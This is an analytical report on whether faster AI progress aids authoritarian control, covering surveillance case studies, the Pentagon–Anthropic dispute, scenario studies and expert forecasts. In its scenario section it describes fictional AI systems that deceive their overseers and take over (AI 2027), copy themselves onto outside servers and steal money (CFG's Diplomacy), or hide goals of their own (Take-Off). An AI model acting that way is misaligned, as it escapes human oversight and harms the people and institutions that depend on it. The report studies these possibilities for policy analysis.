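Anastasopoulos and Lian say that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events. That is true for a given error rate, but better AI could lower the rate. In the invented example, the second column has 99% fewer false alarms than the first and misses no more organisers. Police could investigate the 1,900 people still flagged, and nearly half would be organisers.

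They might not need such an accurate system. Reading the files of all 100,890 people in the first column would take more than 50 officers a year if each file took an hour. An AI model could read them far more quickly. Suppose it flags 90% of the organisers and 1% of the others, as the first system did. That would leave 810 organisers and about 1,000 harmless people, so two mediocre checks would do nearly as well as one excellent check. This works only if the two systems make different mistakes. If both rely on the same misleading phone record, the second will probably repeat the first one's error.

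Police also don't have to search everyone. If they start with 100 known organisers and examine 50 contacts of each, they have at most 5,000 people to check. If 500 of them are organisers, the original system would flag 450 of those and only 45 other people. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is useful for this narrower work because it can identify people already on file and sort leads for human officers. Their argument is strongest against using AI to predict disloyalty across a whole population, which a competent secret police may not need to do.

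There is recent evidence of newer AI being used for this narrower work. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) summarises Anthropic's September disclosure that operators aligned with the Chinese government used its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026 to compile dossiers on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan organisations, Falun Gong practitioners and others. The dossiers included details such as birth dates, immigration dates and social media accounts. Other users linked to Chinese security agencies looked into people who organised commemorations of the Tiananmen Square massacre. They already knew whom they wanted to investigate, so the rarity of dissidents was no obstacle. The disclosure shows that AI has made this work easier, but it doesn't show whether anyone stopped protesting or organising as a result.

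False alarms also matter more to some governments than to others. In Xinjiang, China has combined biometric data, phone tracking and AI risk scores to monitor the Uyghur population. A state willing to punish an entire minority can tolerate an error rate that would force an elected leader from office. It may even find mistakes useful, because people who can't tell what will get them into trouble tend to avoid anything that might. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a related effect, in which people censor themselves because they believe the system detects more than it does. They expect the fear to fade once people see the system fail, though a few well-publicised arrests might restore it.

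### Limits that would remain

Better software can't recover information that never reaches it. People who know that the police are watching leave their phones at home, invent code words or meet in person. In public, many pretend to support the government. A model trained on data from frightened people learns what they consider safe to say, and informants may hold back bad news if they fear being punished for it. More sensors could make up for some of this, and a better model might notice odd gaps in someone's phone record, but neither can detect a decision to protest that a person hasn't yet made.

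Agencies distort information too. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect local officials to hide trouble when leaders demand stability and to exaggerate threats when leaders demand vigilance. Companies that sell surveillance systems also have reason to overstate how well those systems work. Better AI could reduce this problem if the central government received camera footage and payment records directly, because it could then catch some of the lies. But officials would still have to accept the system, and the resistance to Zero Trust, China's anti-corruption system, shows that they may not. The Henan case is a greater difficulty for this solution, because the technology worked and officials used it for their own purposes.

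The hardest limit to remove is the leader's idea of a threat. In the invented example, the police were looking for 1,000 organisers. Suppose the leader instead counts everyone who complains about the government as an enemy, and a million people do. With the original 1% false-alarm rate, the system now flags 900,000 complainers and 90,000 others. About 91% of the people flagged fit the leader's definition, so the system looks extremely accurate, but the police have 990,000 people to deal with, and any organisers among them are hard to find. A more capable model would apply the same definition with fewer errors. Its output could include a warning that the definition was foolish, but that would help only if the leader acted on it.

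AI progress could therefore reduce errors a good deal and improve some of the data, but rulers would still decide whom to pursue and whether to believe unwelcome reports. A government that remains badly informed may be easier to overthrow, but it may also imprison far more people while in power.

### AI in opponents' hands

*The Disruptive Politics of AI* (Feldstein and Joshi, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2026) argues that AI gives authoritarian leaders advantages in scale, speed and efficiency. Falling costs are bringing these within reach of poorer and less capable states, though opponents of a government can use AI as well. The average country's score for digital repression, which includes surveillance, censorship and internet shutdowns, rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025. Feldstein and Joshi say AI is undoubtedly a big factor in the rise. It may be, but they also describe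 elected leaders turning against democratic institutions over the same years, and the scores alone don't show how much each contributed.

The examples of successful resistance owe more to older technology than to AI. In Nepal and Bangladesh, young protesters used smartphones and social media to force leaders from office. In Hungary, critics of the government exposed corruption and reached voters through channels the state didn't control, which helped defeat Orbán. These cases show that digital tools can weaken a ruler, but not that AI helps opponents as much as it helps the police.

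The China Dissent Monitor is a clearer case of AI helping a government's opponents. The project works from outside China because people who gathered information on dissent inside the country went to prison or faced arrest, according to Global Voices' *Chinese citizens find ways to dissent despite the risks* (2023). It uses machine learning, with help from the Taiwanese group Doublethink Lab, to find posts on the Chinese platform Weibo that censored search engines don't return. News reports and partner organisations supply other cases. The software helps a small team keep a record that the Chinese government doesn't want kept. But the campaign of February 2026 reduced that record sharply, because the team can't find posts that a platform has already removed.

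Access to the same models doesn't make a protest group equal to a police force, which can combine a model with phone records, cameras and the power to arrest people. Activists who use a company's model also have to send sensitive information to its servers, as Anastasopoulos and Lian warn, and the company can raise its prices or cut them off. They add that activists may struggle to check openly available models from authoritarian countries for hidden restrictions. But a company's control over its servers can sometimes protect activists. It let Anthropic discover and stop the operators who were compiling dossiers, which Anthropic couldn't have done if they had run a downloadable model on their own computers.

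### Which governments gain most

If the political view is right, governments will differ in how they use the same technology, and data on trade in surveillance AI can help test this. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international deals from 2008 to 2021, drawn mostly from company announcements and news reports. China was the largest exporter, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215.

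Strong democracies bought more surveillance AI, averaging 18.2 deals per country compared with 8.5 for autocracies and weak democracies. But strong democracies also trade more in advanced technology of every kind. When the economists accounted for this by comparing surveillance AI with other products such as robots, autocracies and weak democracies bought a disproportionate amount of surveillance AI, especially from China. American exports showed no such pattern.

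The study also found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in years of domestic unrest, and that their imports had not been rising beforehand. Mature democracies did not respond this way, and unrest did not lead any government to buy more of China's other advanced technology. This pattern resembles the behaviour of the Chinese police and fits the political view well, because the same products were on sale to everyone but only some governments became more likely to buy them during unrest.

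Political institutions also tended to deteriorate in autocracies and weak democracies at the time of these purchases. That doesn't show that AI caused the decline, because a leader cracking down on protest may buy cameras and dismiss judges for the same reason. A signed deal also doesn't show how police used the system, and some buyers were private companies.

Carrozza and colleagues think countries already becoming more authoritarian have the most to gain from AI. China spent decades building a network of neighbourhood committees, local police stations and informants before adding surveillance software. A government without such a network can now buy a ready-made surveillance package, and its successors may find the system hard to remove.

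There is some tension in this argument. If China's control rests on its human network, a country that buys the cameras without the network should get much less from them. Such a country may start with so little surveillance that even a mediocre system is a large improvement. Or newer AI may be able to replace some of the informants, in which case faster progress would help these governments in particular. Repeating the weather comparison in importing countries, with purchases from before and after 2023, would help show which explanation is right.

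Beraja and colleagues found no decline in electoral institutions when mature democracies imported Chinese surveillance AI. But their data end in 2021, before several established democracies began to weaken and before police could buy AI that analyzes documents as well as faces.

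## How democracies have adopted AI for policing, security and administration

Individual cases can show who approved a surveillance AI system, which rule was supposed to limit it, and whether anyone enforced that rule. Trade data can't show these things, though it can show which governments bought the systems. Cases also help separate harms that a new capability made possible from harms that needed only ordinary technology and someone's permission.

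### Six systems in six countries

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) traced six AI systems from conception to current use. Four came from countries that standard indexes rated as democracies: number-plate cameras in the United States, police vans with live facial recognition in Britain, a welfare-fraud model in Amsterdam, and Lavender, an Israeli military system that picks out suspected militants in Gaza. The other two were China's policing platform in Xinjiang and Sfera, which lets passengers on the Moscow metro pay with their faces.

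At ten stages, the researchers asked the same questions about each system, such as who wanted it, how its developers tested it and who could stop it. They then looked for features that help with six authoritarian practices, including weakening oversight and punishing people in advance. Their evidence came from audits, procurement notices, leaks and journalism, most of which they examined in July and August 2025.

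They found merged databases, gaps in the law and users who ignored the rules in both democracies and autocracies, although they had expected these features to differ greatly between the two. They also concluded that authoritarian uses of AI don't depend on highly capable models. In Xinjiang, the cameras used advanced computer vision, but people were chosen for detention using simple rules. Moscow introduced Sfera as a convenience for passengers, and by 2022 police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests.

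The Israeli military says its analysts verify that each target identified with Lavender meets legal criteria. Journalists reported that analysts spent about 20 seconds on each one, mostly checking that the person was male, although the system made mistakes in about 10% of cases. If that is right, the analysts could have refused a target but rarely did, and an army can lose some of the protection that the replacement view describes even when it keeps its human analysts.

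The checks worked in Amsterdam, where the city abandoned SlimmeCheck, a model that flagged possibly fraudulent welfare applications, after several audits. In tests the model was more likely to flag foreign citizens wrongly, and the city cited data showing that it did worse than the existing process. It is the only one of the six systems officials formally shut down. British police had more freedom. Thirteen forces used the vans under a patchwork of recommendations, and outside auditors found operators had wide discretion over when a deployment was proportionate.

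The finding that regime type matters little is weak because the method records whether a feature is present, not how much harm it does. A Dutch pilot and a Chinese detention programme can both count as using group traits against minorities. Sania and colleagues also left the study of features that limit harm for later work. In *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, Bernard (2026) notes that their results showed control of information and pre-emptive repression in the Chinese and Russian systems, while safeguards that existed mostly on paper were more of a problem in the American and Israeli ones. Politics seems to have affected what kind of harm occurred and whether anyone stopped it.

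### Number-plate cameras and shared responsibility

Flock Safety, an American company, sells cameras that read the number plates of passing cars and compare them with lists such as the FBI's national crime database. Reading plates is easy for AI, and British police were doing it by computer decades ago. The size of the network is newer, and Sania and colleagues put it at more than 6,000 cities.

No single authority approved this network. Police departments, businesses and homeowners' associations each bought cameras. The private customers own the data their cameras collect, but they get no legal training and face weaker oversight than the police. Officers must record a reason for every search, but investigators found that many wrote reasons too vague to audit. Some states restrict what federal agencies can do with plate data, but informal favours from local users help those agencies get around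 the restrictions. A news report cited in the study describes a Texas officer who searched cameras nationwide for a woman who had had an abortion. Flock had no way to detect this kind of abuse.

Dividing power among many bodies usually protects people because one refusal can stop a leader who needs them all to agree. A shared camera network lacks this protection if one member's agreement is enough for a search. Suppose 100 police departments can search the same cameras, and each would turn down an improper request 95% of the time. If they decided independently, the chance that all of them would refuse is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. Real departments don't decide independently, and few agents would ask a hundred of them, but each additional department with access gives an agent another chance to find one that will agree.

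Better AI would have made little difference to the Texas search, but a technical block on searches outside the officer's own state might have prevented it. Sania and colleagues recommend building limits into the software because rules that rely on the user's honesty are easy to evade.

### Data that agencies can buy

The US Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that police generally need a warrant to get records of a person's past movements from a phone company. Federal agencies have still bought location data from brokers without a warrant, reasoning that the ruling doesn't cover commercially available information. A bill to end this practice passed the House of Representatives in 2024 but did not become law.

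Until recently, agencies couldn't analyse most of the data they collected. Ball helped to report Edward Snowden's revelations about mass surveillance by the National Security Agency. In *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (2026), he recalls that the agency had spent billions of dollars, and that the success it could show Congress was finding one $8,500 donation to a Somali terrorist group.

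Ball thinks language models have removed this limit. He imagines federal agents trying to identify who runs anonymous accounts that post about protests. A person who once used such an account to log in to a delivery service has linked it to a real name and perhaps a home address, and a model could search purchased data for millions of these links. Ball argues that every tool in this scenario already exists. In his view, pervasive surveillance now depends on policy and budgets rather than on how soon AI improves.

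His argument gives capability a larger role than that conclusion suggests. The legal gap existed before the models, but it exposed relatively few people while analysis was slow and expensive. It became far more dangerous when software could do that analysis at scale, a change no legislature voted for. But that advance has already happened, so decisions about this kind of surveillance now matter more than the capabilities of the next model.

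Besides buying data, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the American deportation agency, hired the data company Palantir in April 2025, for about $30 million, to build ImmigrationOS, which combines records to help officers choose whom to deport first. Bernard notes that such tools have recently drawn scrutiny. ICE didn't need a new law to order the software, and Congress could restrain the agency through its budget only if a majority wanted to. Combining records doesn't require the most capable AI models, though a better model could match more records with misspelled names or old addresses. It is hard to tell how many arrests the software caused, because ICE's budget and workforce grew over the same period.

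### Face matching in Delhi

Delhi's police acquired facial recognition to help find missing children. During the 2019 protests against a new citizenship law, the *Indian Express* discovered that they also kept sets of photographs with labels such as "habitual protesters". *AI Governance at the Edge of Democratic Backsliding* (2026), by the Center for the Study of Organized Hate and the Internet Freedom Foundation, recounts the episode. Both are campaigning organisations, but the central fact comes from the newspaper's investigation. Police later used facial recognition to identify suspects after the city's deadly riots in 2020.

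The software was ordinary for its time. The police were able to change its purpose on their own because India had no specific law on facial recognition and no judge had to approve each use. Publicity didn't stop the expansion, and the police have since announced plans for 10,000 more AI cameras. This happened during a long decline in India's democracy scores, so an official who objected could expect less support than one in Amsterdam.

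A plan in the state of Maharashtra suggests that some governments will use AI tools before they work. Its chief minister announced a tool that would help police identify illegal immigrants from Bangladesh by their speech. He said it was 60% accurate and would reach 100% within months. If police screened 10,000 people, of whom 200 were in the country illegally, and the tool was right about 60% of each group, it would flag 120 of the 200, along with 3,920 people who were there legally. Linguists doubt any tool could do the job, because people on both sides of the border speak overlapping dialects of Bengali. Faster AI progress wouldn't solve this, since an accent doesn't reveal citizenship.

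### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic concerned much more capable AI and began before anyone had shown that the military was misusing it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and the terms for the military always prohibited using them for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

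In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but insisted on keeping those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A promise to obey the law wouldn't resolve the concern about surveillance, since an agency may be able to buy and analyse data on Americans legally. The Pentagon publicly denied wanting to do either of the things Anthropic feared.

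On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company's concerns were understandable but that no supplier would have a veto. He set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic refused, he would either treat it as a danger to national security and declare it a supply-chain risk, or treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

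Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. In early March the department made formal designations under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. The table combines the California court's account with the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

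| | Federal court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, on sabotage of military systems | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| First ruling | Blocked the designation in March | Declined to pause it on 8 April |
| Main ruling | Found it unlawful on 27 August | Upheld it, 2–1, on 25 September |

The judges took very different views of the government's motives. In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the administration had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The Pentagon first warned that Anthropic might alter Claude or switch it off during an operation, but the evidence showed that the company had no access to models once the military had installed them. The department then cited the risk that a future version might be sabotaged instead. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, one of his under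 secretaries emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing a contract.

The majority in Washington held that the defence secretary was responsible for weighing the risks of a new technology. It found "ample support" for his decision (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The two rulings can both stand because they concern different laws, although they conflict over much of the same conduct. The difference in laws probably also explains why a Pentagon official could insist, a week after the Pentagon lost in California, that Anthropic was still a designated risk (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*).

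On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision would let the Pentagon punish companies for refusing its demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would agree, because it had overturned pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, the 2018 law keeps Claude out of the department's supply chain, while the California ruling blocks the wider bans.

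### Companies and courts as checks

Anthropic's restrictions existed only in the contract. The company couldn't see what the military typed into Claude and had no technical way to block forbidden uses, so it depended on the customer's honesty, much as Flock's search records do. Its main leverage was refusing to sell, which works only if other suppliers refuse too. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors to choose from, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. Employees of OpenAI and Google later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but in a personal capacity.

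Refusing was also expensive. Anthropic told the California court that reinstating the measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A smaller company might have given in. But Anthropic's advanced product gave it leverage that a camera manufacturer wouldn't have. In April, during the lawsuits, officials discussed how to use its Mythos model, and the National Security Agency reportedly began to deploy it.

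This kind of check is open to a democratic objection. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business but shouldn't keep control over lawful military uses of a vital technology. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's board, and people who worry about AI-enabled coups worry about company leaders as well as presidents. A company veto that can block abuses could also block legitimate orders. Congress could answer this objection by writing the two restrictions into law, which would bind the Pentagon and all its suppliers.

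The two courts decided whether the government could punish Anthropic, which had refused to help the military use AI for mass surveillance of Americans, but not whether the military may conduct such surveillance. Judge Lin stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier, so even if Anthropic won completely, the Pentagon could buy similar AI from a company that set no conditions.

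The courts were also slow by the standards of AI. The California court blocked the first designation within weeks, which limited the damage, but the appeals court's main ruling came almost seven months after the ban. If METR's time horizons double every four months, they more than triple in that time. The delay did little harm here because the case depended on free speech and procurement law. A similar delay would matter more in a case about what a particular model could safely do, since the military might replace the model before the judges ruled.

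### Officials who can refuse

If companies and courts are unreliable checks, more depends on the officials who receive the orders. Nagawa (2026) argues in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* that civil servants can resist abuses of power partly because politicians can't see everything they think and do. An official who objects to an order may delay it, leak it or find a reason not to cooperate. But states now collect more data on their own staff, and AI can combine records once kept in separate systems. Nagawa warns that illiberal leaders can use AI to find and punish, on a large scale, officials they consider disloyal.

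Monitoring officials requires much less capable AI than replacing them would. The ministry can keep its staff, who obey because they expect to be caught if they don't.

An AI system could miss most deliberate delays and still be likely to flag an official who repeats them. Suppose an official handles 200 files a year and deliberately delays 10 of them. A manager who checks a random 2% of files and always recognises a deliberate delay has only about an 18% chance of catching the official that year. An AI system that reads every file but recognises only 30% of deliberate delays has about a 97% chance of flagging at least one.

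It may still be unable to pick the official out. If it also wrongly flags 5% of ordinary files, the disobedient official gets about 12 or 13 flags a year and a loyal colleague gets 10, which is too close to tell them apart. If the rate of false flags falls to 0.1%, they get about 3 and 0.2, an obvious difference. Better AI would therefore make slow, quiet resistance much harder. Leaks are easier to trace even with weaker AI, because investigators start from a known document and a short list of people who opened it.

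Officials may also resist being monitored, as Chinese bureaucrats did when an anti-corruption system began to flag them. Some monitoring is justified, because democracies need to catch officials who take bribes. Civil servants can also obstruct lawful reforms as well as illegal orders, and a ban on all analysis of staff records would protect both kinds of obstruction.

Nagawa proposes updating the laws that protect officials' autonomy to account for abundant data. For example, a law could let auditors search payment records for fraud but forbid ministers to combine staff emails, door logs and political donations into a measure of loyalty. It could also give officials the right to see and challenge any data used to dismiss them, and keep their contacts with inspectors and legislators out of the monitoring system. Someone outside the ministry would have to enforce these rules. The rules would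 also have to be in place early, because a leader with a reliable majority could repeal them or never pass them.

### Which cases needed advanced AI

The last column of the table names the check that mattered most in each case.

| Case | AI required | What opened the way | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock cameras | Plate reading | Many separate purchases | Search records, easy to evade |
| Amsterdam welfare model | Ordinary prediction | A city project | Testing, which ended it |
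| Delhi police | Face matching | Police changed its purpose | Press scrutiny, which didn't stop it |
| Purchased data | Models that read in bulk | An old legal gap and newer AI | Congress, which left the gap open |
| ICE targeting software | Record matching | An agency contract | Congress's control of spending |
| Pentagon and Anthropic | Frontier models | A demand for all lawful uses | Contract terms and two courts |
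| Monitoring officials | Models that read in bulk | Access to staff records | Employment law |

In the Flock, Delhi and ICE cases, the harm required only ordinary AI and permission to use it. A different decision by a police chief, a legislature or a buyer could have prevented or limited that harm. Bulk analysis of purchased data and close monitoring of officials did require a new capability, but current language models already have much of it.

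Autonomous warfare is the only use that clearly depends on further AI progress. Anthropic argued against it on the grounds that Claude was not yet reliable enough. Better models weaken that objection but strengthen Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance, because a more capable model can find out more from the same data.

Researchers and journalists chose most of the cases in the table because they were already worried about them, so the table can't show what share of government AI systems cause harm or what share of harms need advanced AI. Many public bodies may use similar tools without incident, and some abuses remain secret. The selection probably also favours older technology. Delhi's photo sets came to light after the police had owned the software for some time, and reporters have had years to investigate number-plate cameras but only months to investigate the models that governments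 began using in 2026.

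## What scenario studies and expert forecasts show when AI speed is varied

The surveillance and procurement cases show what governments did with AI at the pace it actually advanced, but not whether Delhi's police or the Pentagon would have acted differently if progress had been slower. To study other speeds, researchers have to write scenarios or ask people for forecasts under different assumptions.

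### What a scenario can and can't show

A scenario, a detailed story about how the future might go, can show that an outcome is possible. If every step from today's world to an AI-enabled coup seems believable, anyone who calls such a coup impossible has to say which step would fail.

A scenario can't show how likely its outcome is. Each added detail tends to make it more convincing but less probable. A scenario with ten steps, each with an 80% chance of following from the last, has about an 11% chance of coming true as written (0.8^10).

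Scenarios also cannot show what causes what, because the writer decides what happens next. Comparing two scenarios that differed only in AI speed would at least show what their writer thinks speed does, but scenarios usually differ in several ways at once.

Three studies illustrate this. The British government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (Government Office for Science, 2026) is meant to help officials test their policies. *The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), presents five scenarios with two endings each. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a single path in great detail until it splits in two.

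| Study | What varies | What is fixed or left out | Where power concentrates or democracy suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science | AI capability in 2030 and five other uncertainties | New British policy; domestic politics | Manipulation of voters (slow); a US partnership with "extreme power" (fast) |
| CFG | Fast or gradual progress; one dominant developer or several | Courts, parties and most of electoral politics | Cybercrime and new police powers, or corporate dominance (gradual); a few licensed firms (fast) |
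| Kokotajlo and colleagues | One decision in the middle of rapid progress | The rapid progress itself | AI takes over in one ending; a small committee controls it in the other |

### Five British scenarios

The Government Office for Science scored each of its scenarios from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties: capability, access to models, security, adoption, loss of jobs, and international cooperation. Even a capability score of 1 means AI substantially better than in 2026, so no scenario describes a world where progress has stopped.

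The slowest scenario, Slow Burn, and the fastest, Take-Off, differ on all six scores, so the contrast between them can't be attributed to capability. Comparing the two middle scenarios, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, is more useful because both score 3 on capability. In each, AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks. In Augmented Growth, law and custom keep people involved in most decisions, and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, companies replace staff as fast as they can, unemployment reaches recession levels, and wage tax revenue falls. The few people who still approve AI decisions overrule them less and less.

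This pair of scenarios comes close to the view that replacing people is the main danger. The same AI leaves people with much more influence in one world than in the other, and the gap opens within a few years. But the two worlds also differ in how well countries cooperate and how many companies lead the field. Officials and experts chose the outcomes, so the pair shows that informed people find both futures coherent.

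Political harm also occurs in Slow Burn, where progress slows after 2028 and few organisations give AI much freedom. Hostile states use AI agents to hold persuasive conversations with voters before elections, and trust in the democratic process falls. This harm depends very little on domestic adoption, because the people using the agents are abroad. In the study, slow progress also has two longer-term risks. China might overtake the United States, and institutions might relax and then be unprepared for a sudden breakthrough. The first risk matters here because an autocracy overtaking the democracies was one of the two largest routes to extreme power concentration in nonplus's estimate.

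None of the five scenarios names authoritarian rule as an outcome, though Take-Off comes closest. From 2029 the US government and the leading American companies jointly control the best AI, the public gets systems about six months behind, and the partnership directs millions of AI workers that extend its lead. This would fit exclusive access, one of Forethought's three warning signs for a coup. But the scenario's main danger is an AI system that hides goals of its own, and no politician tries to use the partnership to stay in office.

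The omission follows from the method, which leaves out new British policy so that officials can add their own and see how it performs. None of the six uncertainties concerns courts, parties or elections. The Government Office for Science also generally assumed that more capable AI leads to more adoption, while admitting that it might not. As a result, no scenario combines very capable AI with slow adoption, which is roughly the future that Narayanan and Kapoor expect, so the scenarios don't provide evidence for or against their view.

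Britain's health department adapted the scenarios by assuming highly capable AI in every case and varying other conditions, such as how deeply hospitals adopted it and whether they depended on foreign suppliers. This approach would suit the question of authoritarian harm better than the original scenarios do. An interior ministry could vary judicial independence and the rules on police data to see where its safeguards might fail at a given level of AI capability.

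### Gradual progress with bad endings

CFG's scenarios more deliberately separate the speed of AI progress from the concentration of AI development. In some, AI speeds up its own development and progresses quickly, while in others it reaches a limit and improves gradually. Either can happen with one dominant developer or several competitors.

Two of the scenarios with gradual progress end badly. In Plateau, an American company releases a model for anyone to download, and a research group strips out its protections. Criminals use it to attack shops and town halls, while false stories flood social media. The European Union turns its cybersecurity agency into a police force with emergency powers, and a new American president calls AI crime a form of terrorism. An elected leader who wanted to weaken the courts would find these powers useful, though CFG doesn't describe anyone abusing them.

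Plateau is weaker evidence of harm under slow progress than it first appears, because the AI is more capable in its bad ending than in its good one. Both endings belong to the gradual scenario, but the bad one begins when one company's huge gamble on a larger model pays off. In the good ending, the same gamble yields only modest gains.

Big AI offers a fairer comparison. In both endings, AI systems still need human supervision and five American companies dominate the market. In the better ending, the United States restricts open models at home, but a European company builds a competitive alternative that customers can switch to. In the worse one, an American order also limits what cloud providers in other countries may host, European efforts fall behind, and the companies threaten to withdraw from Europe unless it weakens its rules. The endings differ more because of the reach of the American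 order and the strength of European industry than because of a difference in AI. However, the scenario describes companies gaining power over governments, which is a loss of democratic control but not a dictatorship.

Fast progress can also end in cooperation rather than a contest for power. In Diplomacy, an AI system copies itself onto outside servers and steals about $140,000, which alarms governments into cooperating. The United States and China agree to stop their companies releasing more capable models to the public, while both keep developing them in private. In the better ending, researchers solve the main safety problems and a treaty licenses a few companies to build advanced AI.

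The agreement protects people from terrorists who might misuse the models, but it also gives companies, armed forces and security agencies AI that nobody else may use. CFG presents the agreement as a partial success for safety, although it creates one of the conditions that Forethought associates with a coup. The scenario doesn't explore that possibility.

CFG's account of its method shows that its assumptions shaped the results. The team started from nine yes-or-no questions, which allow 512 combinations, and discarded the combinations it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It ruled out an arms race without AI that automates AI research because it thought governments would not see enough at stake. Arms races occur only with fast progress in these scenarios because CFG assumed they would. That assumption may be reasonable, but the scenarios aren't evidence for it.

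None of the nine questions covers judicial independence or whether leaders accept defeat. The closest is whether safeguards can prevent large-scale misuse of AI, including political persuasion that shifts election results by more than 3%. That question covers only persuasion the developer didn't intend, so it would exclude a government ordering a developer to help it win an election. CFG considered including the 2024 American election as a separate factor but left it out because it thought the result would matter mainly through other factors, such as export controls and rivalry with China. That choice makes sense in a study of AI development, but it leaves a serious gap for anyone studying whether an elected president might use AI to weaken Congress.

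### One decision during rapid progress

Unlike the other two teams, which say their scenarios aren't predictions, Kokotajlo and colleagues aimed for "predictive accuracy". They drew on about 25 role-playing exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In their scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months and uses its AI to speed up its own research.

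The story splits into two endings when the people in charge find signs that their best system is deceiving them. In the "race" ending, they keep using it because China is close behind, and the AI eventually takes over. In the "slowdown" ending, they switch to systems they can understand better, and a small committee of company leaders and officials ends up controlling a superintelligence.

The second ending is the hopeful one, but it leaves a few people with vast power. Democracy survives if they want to keep elections and courts. If one of them could make the AI obey only that person, the story might continue much like one of the coups Forethought describes. A brief slowdown that prevents an AI takeover would not necessarily prevent a takeover by humans.

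Superintelligence arrives within a few years in both endings, so neither tests slow progress. The split between them shows how much a single decision might matter once progress is fast. But a handful of people make that decision with little time, which is the situation that worries people who think speed drives the risk. The endings also differ in technical luck, because the slowdown works only because the safer systems turn out to be controllable.

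In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that when they published the scenario, 2027 was their single most likely year for human-level AI, but their median dates were somewhat later. Even when one year is more likely than any other, the event can still be more likely than not to come after it. Similarly, the scenario's plot could be the most likely single path and still be improbable.

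### What the LEAP panel forecast

Forecasts can supply the probabilities that scenarios lack. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly asks the same people about the future of AI. LEAP had 339 experts from industry, academia and policy when *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) introduced it. It also surveys members of the public and "superforecasters", people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments.

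The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of the ninth survey (Wave 9), which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and covered authoritarianism and several other risks. For many questions, panellists had to assume a particular rate of AI progress up to 2030. Under slow progress, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. Under rapid progress, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

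These definitions describe two levels of AI capability at the same date, 2030, and don't specify how widely AI is adopted. In its first survey, in 2025, LEAP told panellists that regulation or slow integration might keep institutions from using everything AI could do. Forecasters therefore had to guess how many police forces and ministries would adopt it.

The slow scenario also assumed less progress than its name suggests. In the 2025 version, AI at the end of 2030 could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. According to the Government Office for Science, METR's time horizon for software tasks had already reached 12 hours by February 2026. METR's tasks are tidier than most freelance work, so the two measures aren't equivalent. But if Wave 9 kept the same definition, panellists had to imagine a sharp slowdown lasting more than four years,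 at least in software, so the comparison may be closer to one between rapid progress and a near halt.

Two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, are authoritarian by the survey's definition. With no assumption about AI progress, the median expert and the median superforecaster expected roughly the same number in 2040. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of four or more at about 25%, and of five or more at 5%. The Forecasting Research Institute interprets four or more to mean that at least two of the other eight would have become authoritarian: the United States, Germany, Japan, Britain, India, France, Italy and Canada.

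If these figures came from one forecaster, the average risk for each of the eight countries would be at least about 7%. The 25% chance of losing two or more adds at least 0.5 to the expected number of losses, and the 5% chance of losing a third adds another 0.05, which makes 0.55 losses across eight countries, or 6.9% each. If all eight had the same independent risk, a risk of about 12% would produce numbers close to the published ones and a 64% chance of losing at least one. But the risks are probably not independent, because a technique or political movement that succeeds in one democracy can spread to others.

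### The comparison that is missing

"About two" is a central estimate, while 25% is the chance of an unusually bad outcome, so these results don't show that rapid progress raises the expected number from two to four. The table shows the median expert's answers to the authoritarianism question and two others. A dash means that the institute's summary gives no figure.

| Question | Slow progress | No assumption | Rapid progress |
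|---|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | – | 5% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | – | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | – | $70 billion |
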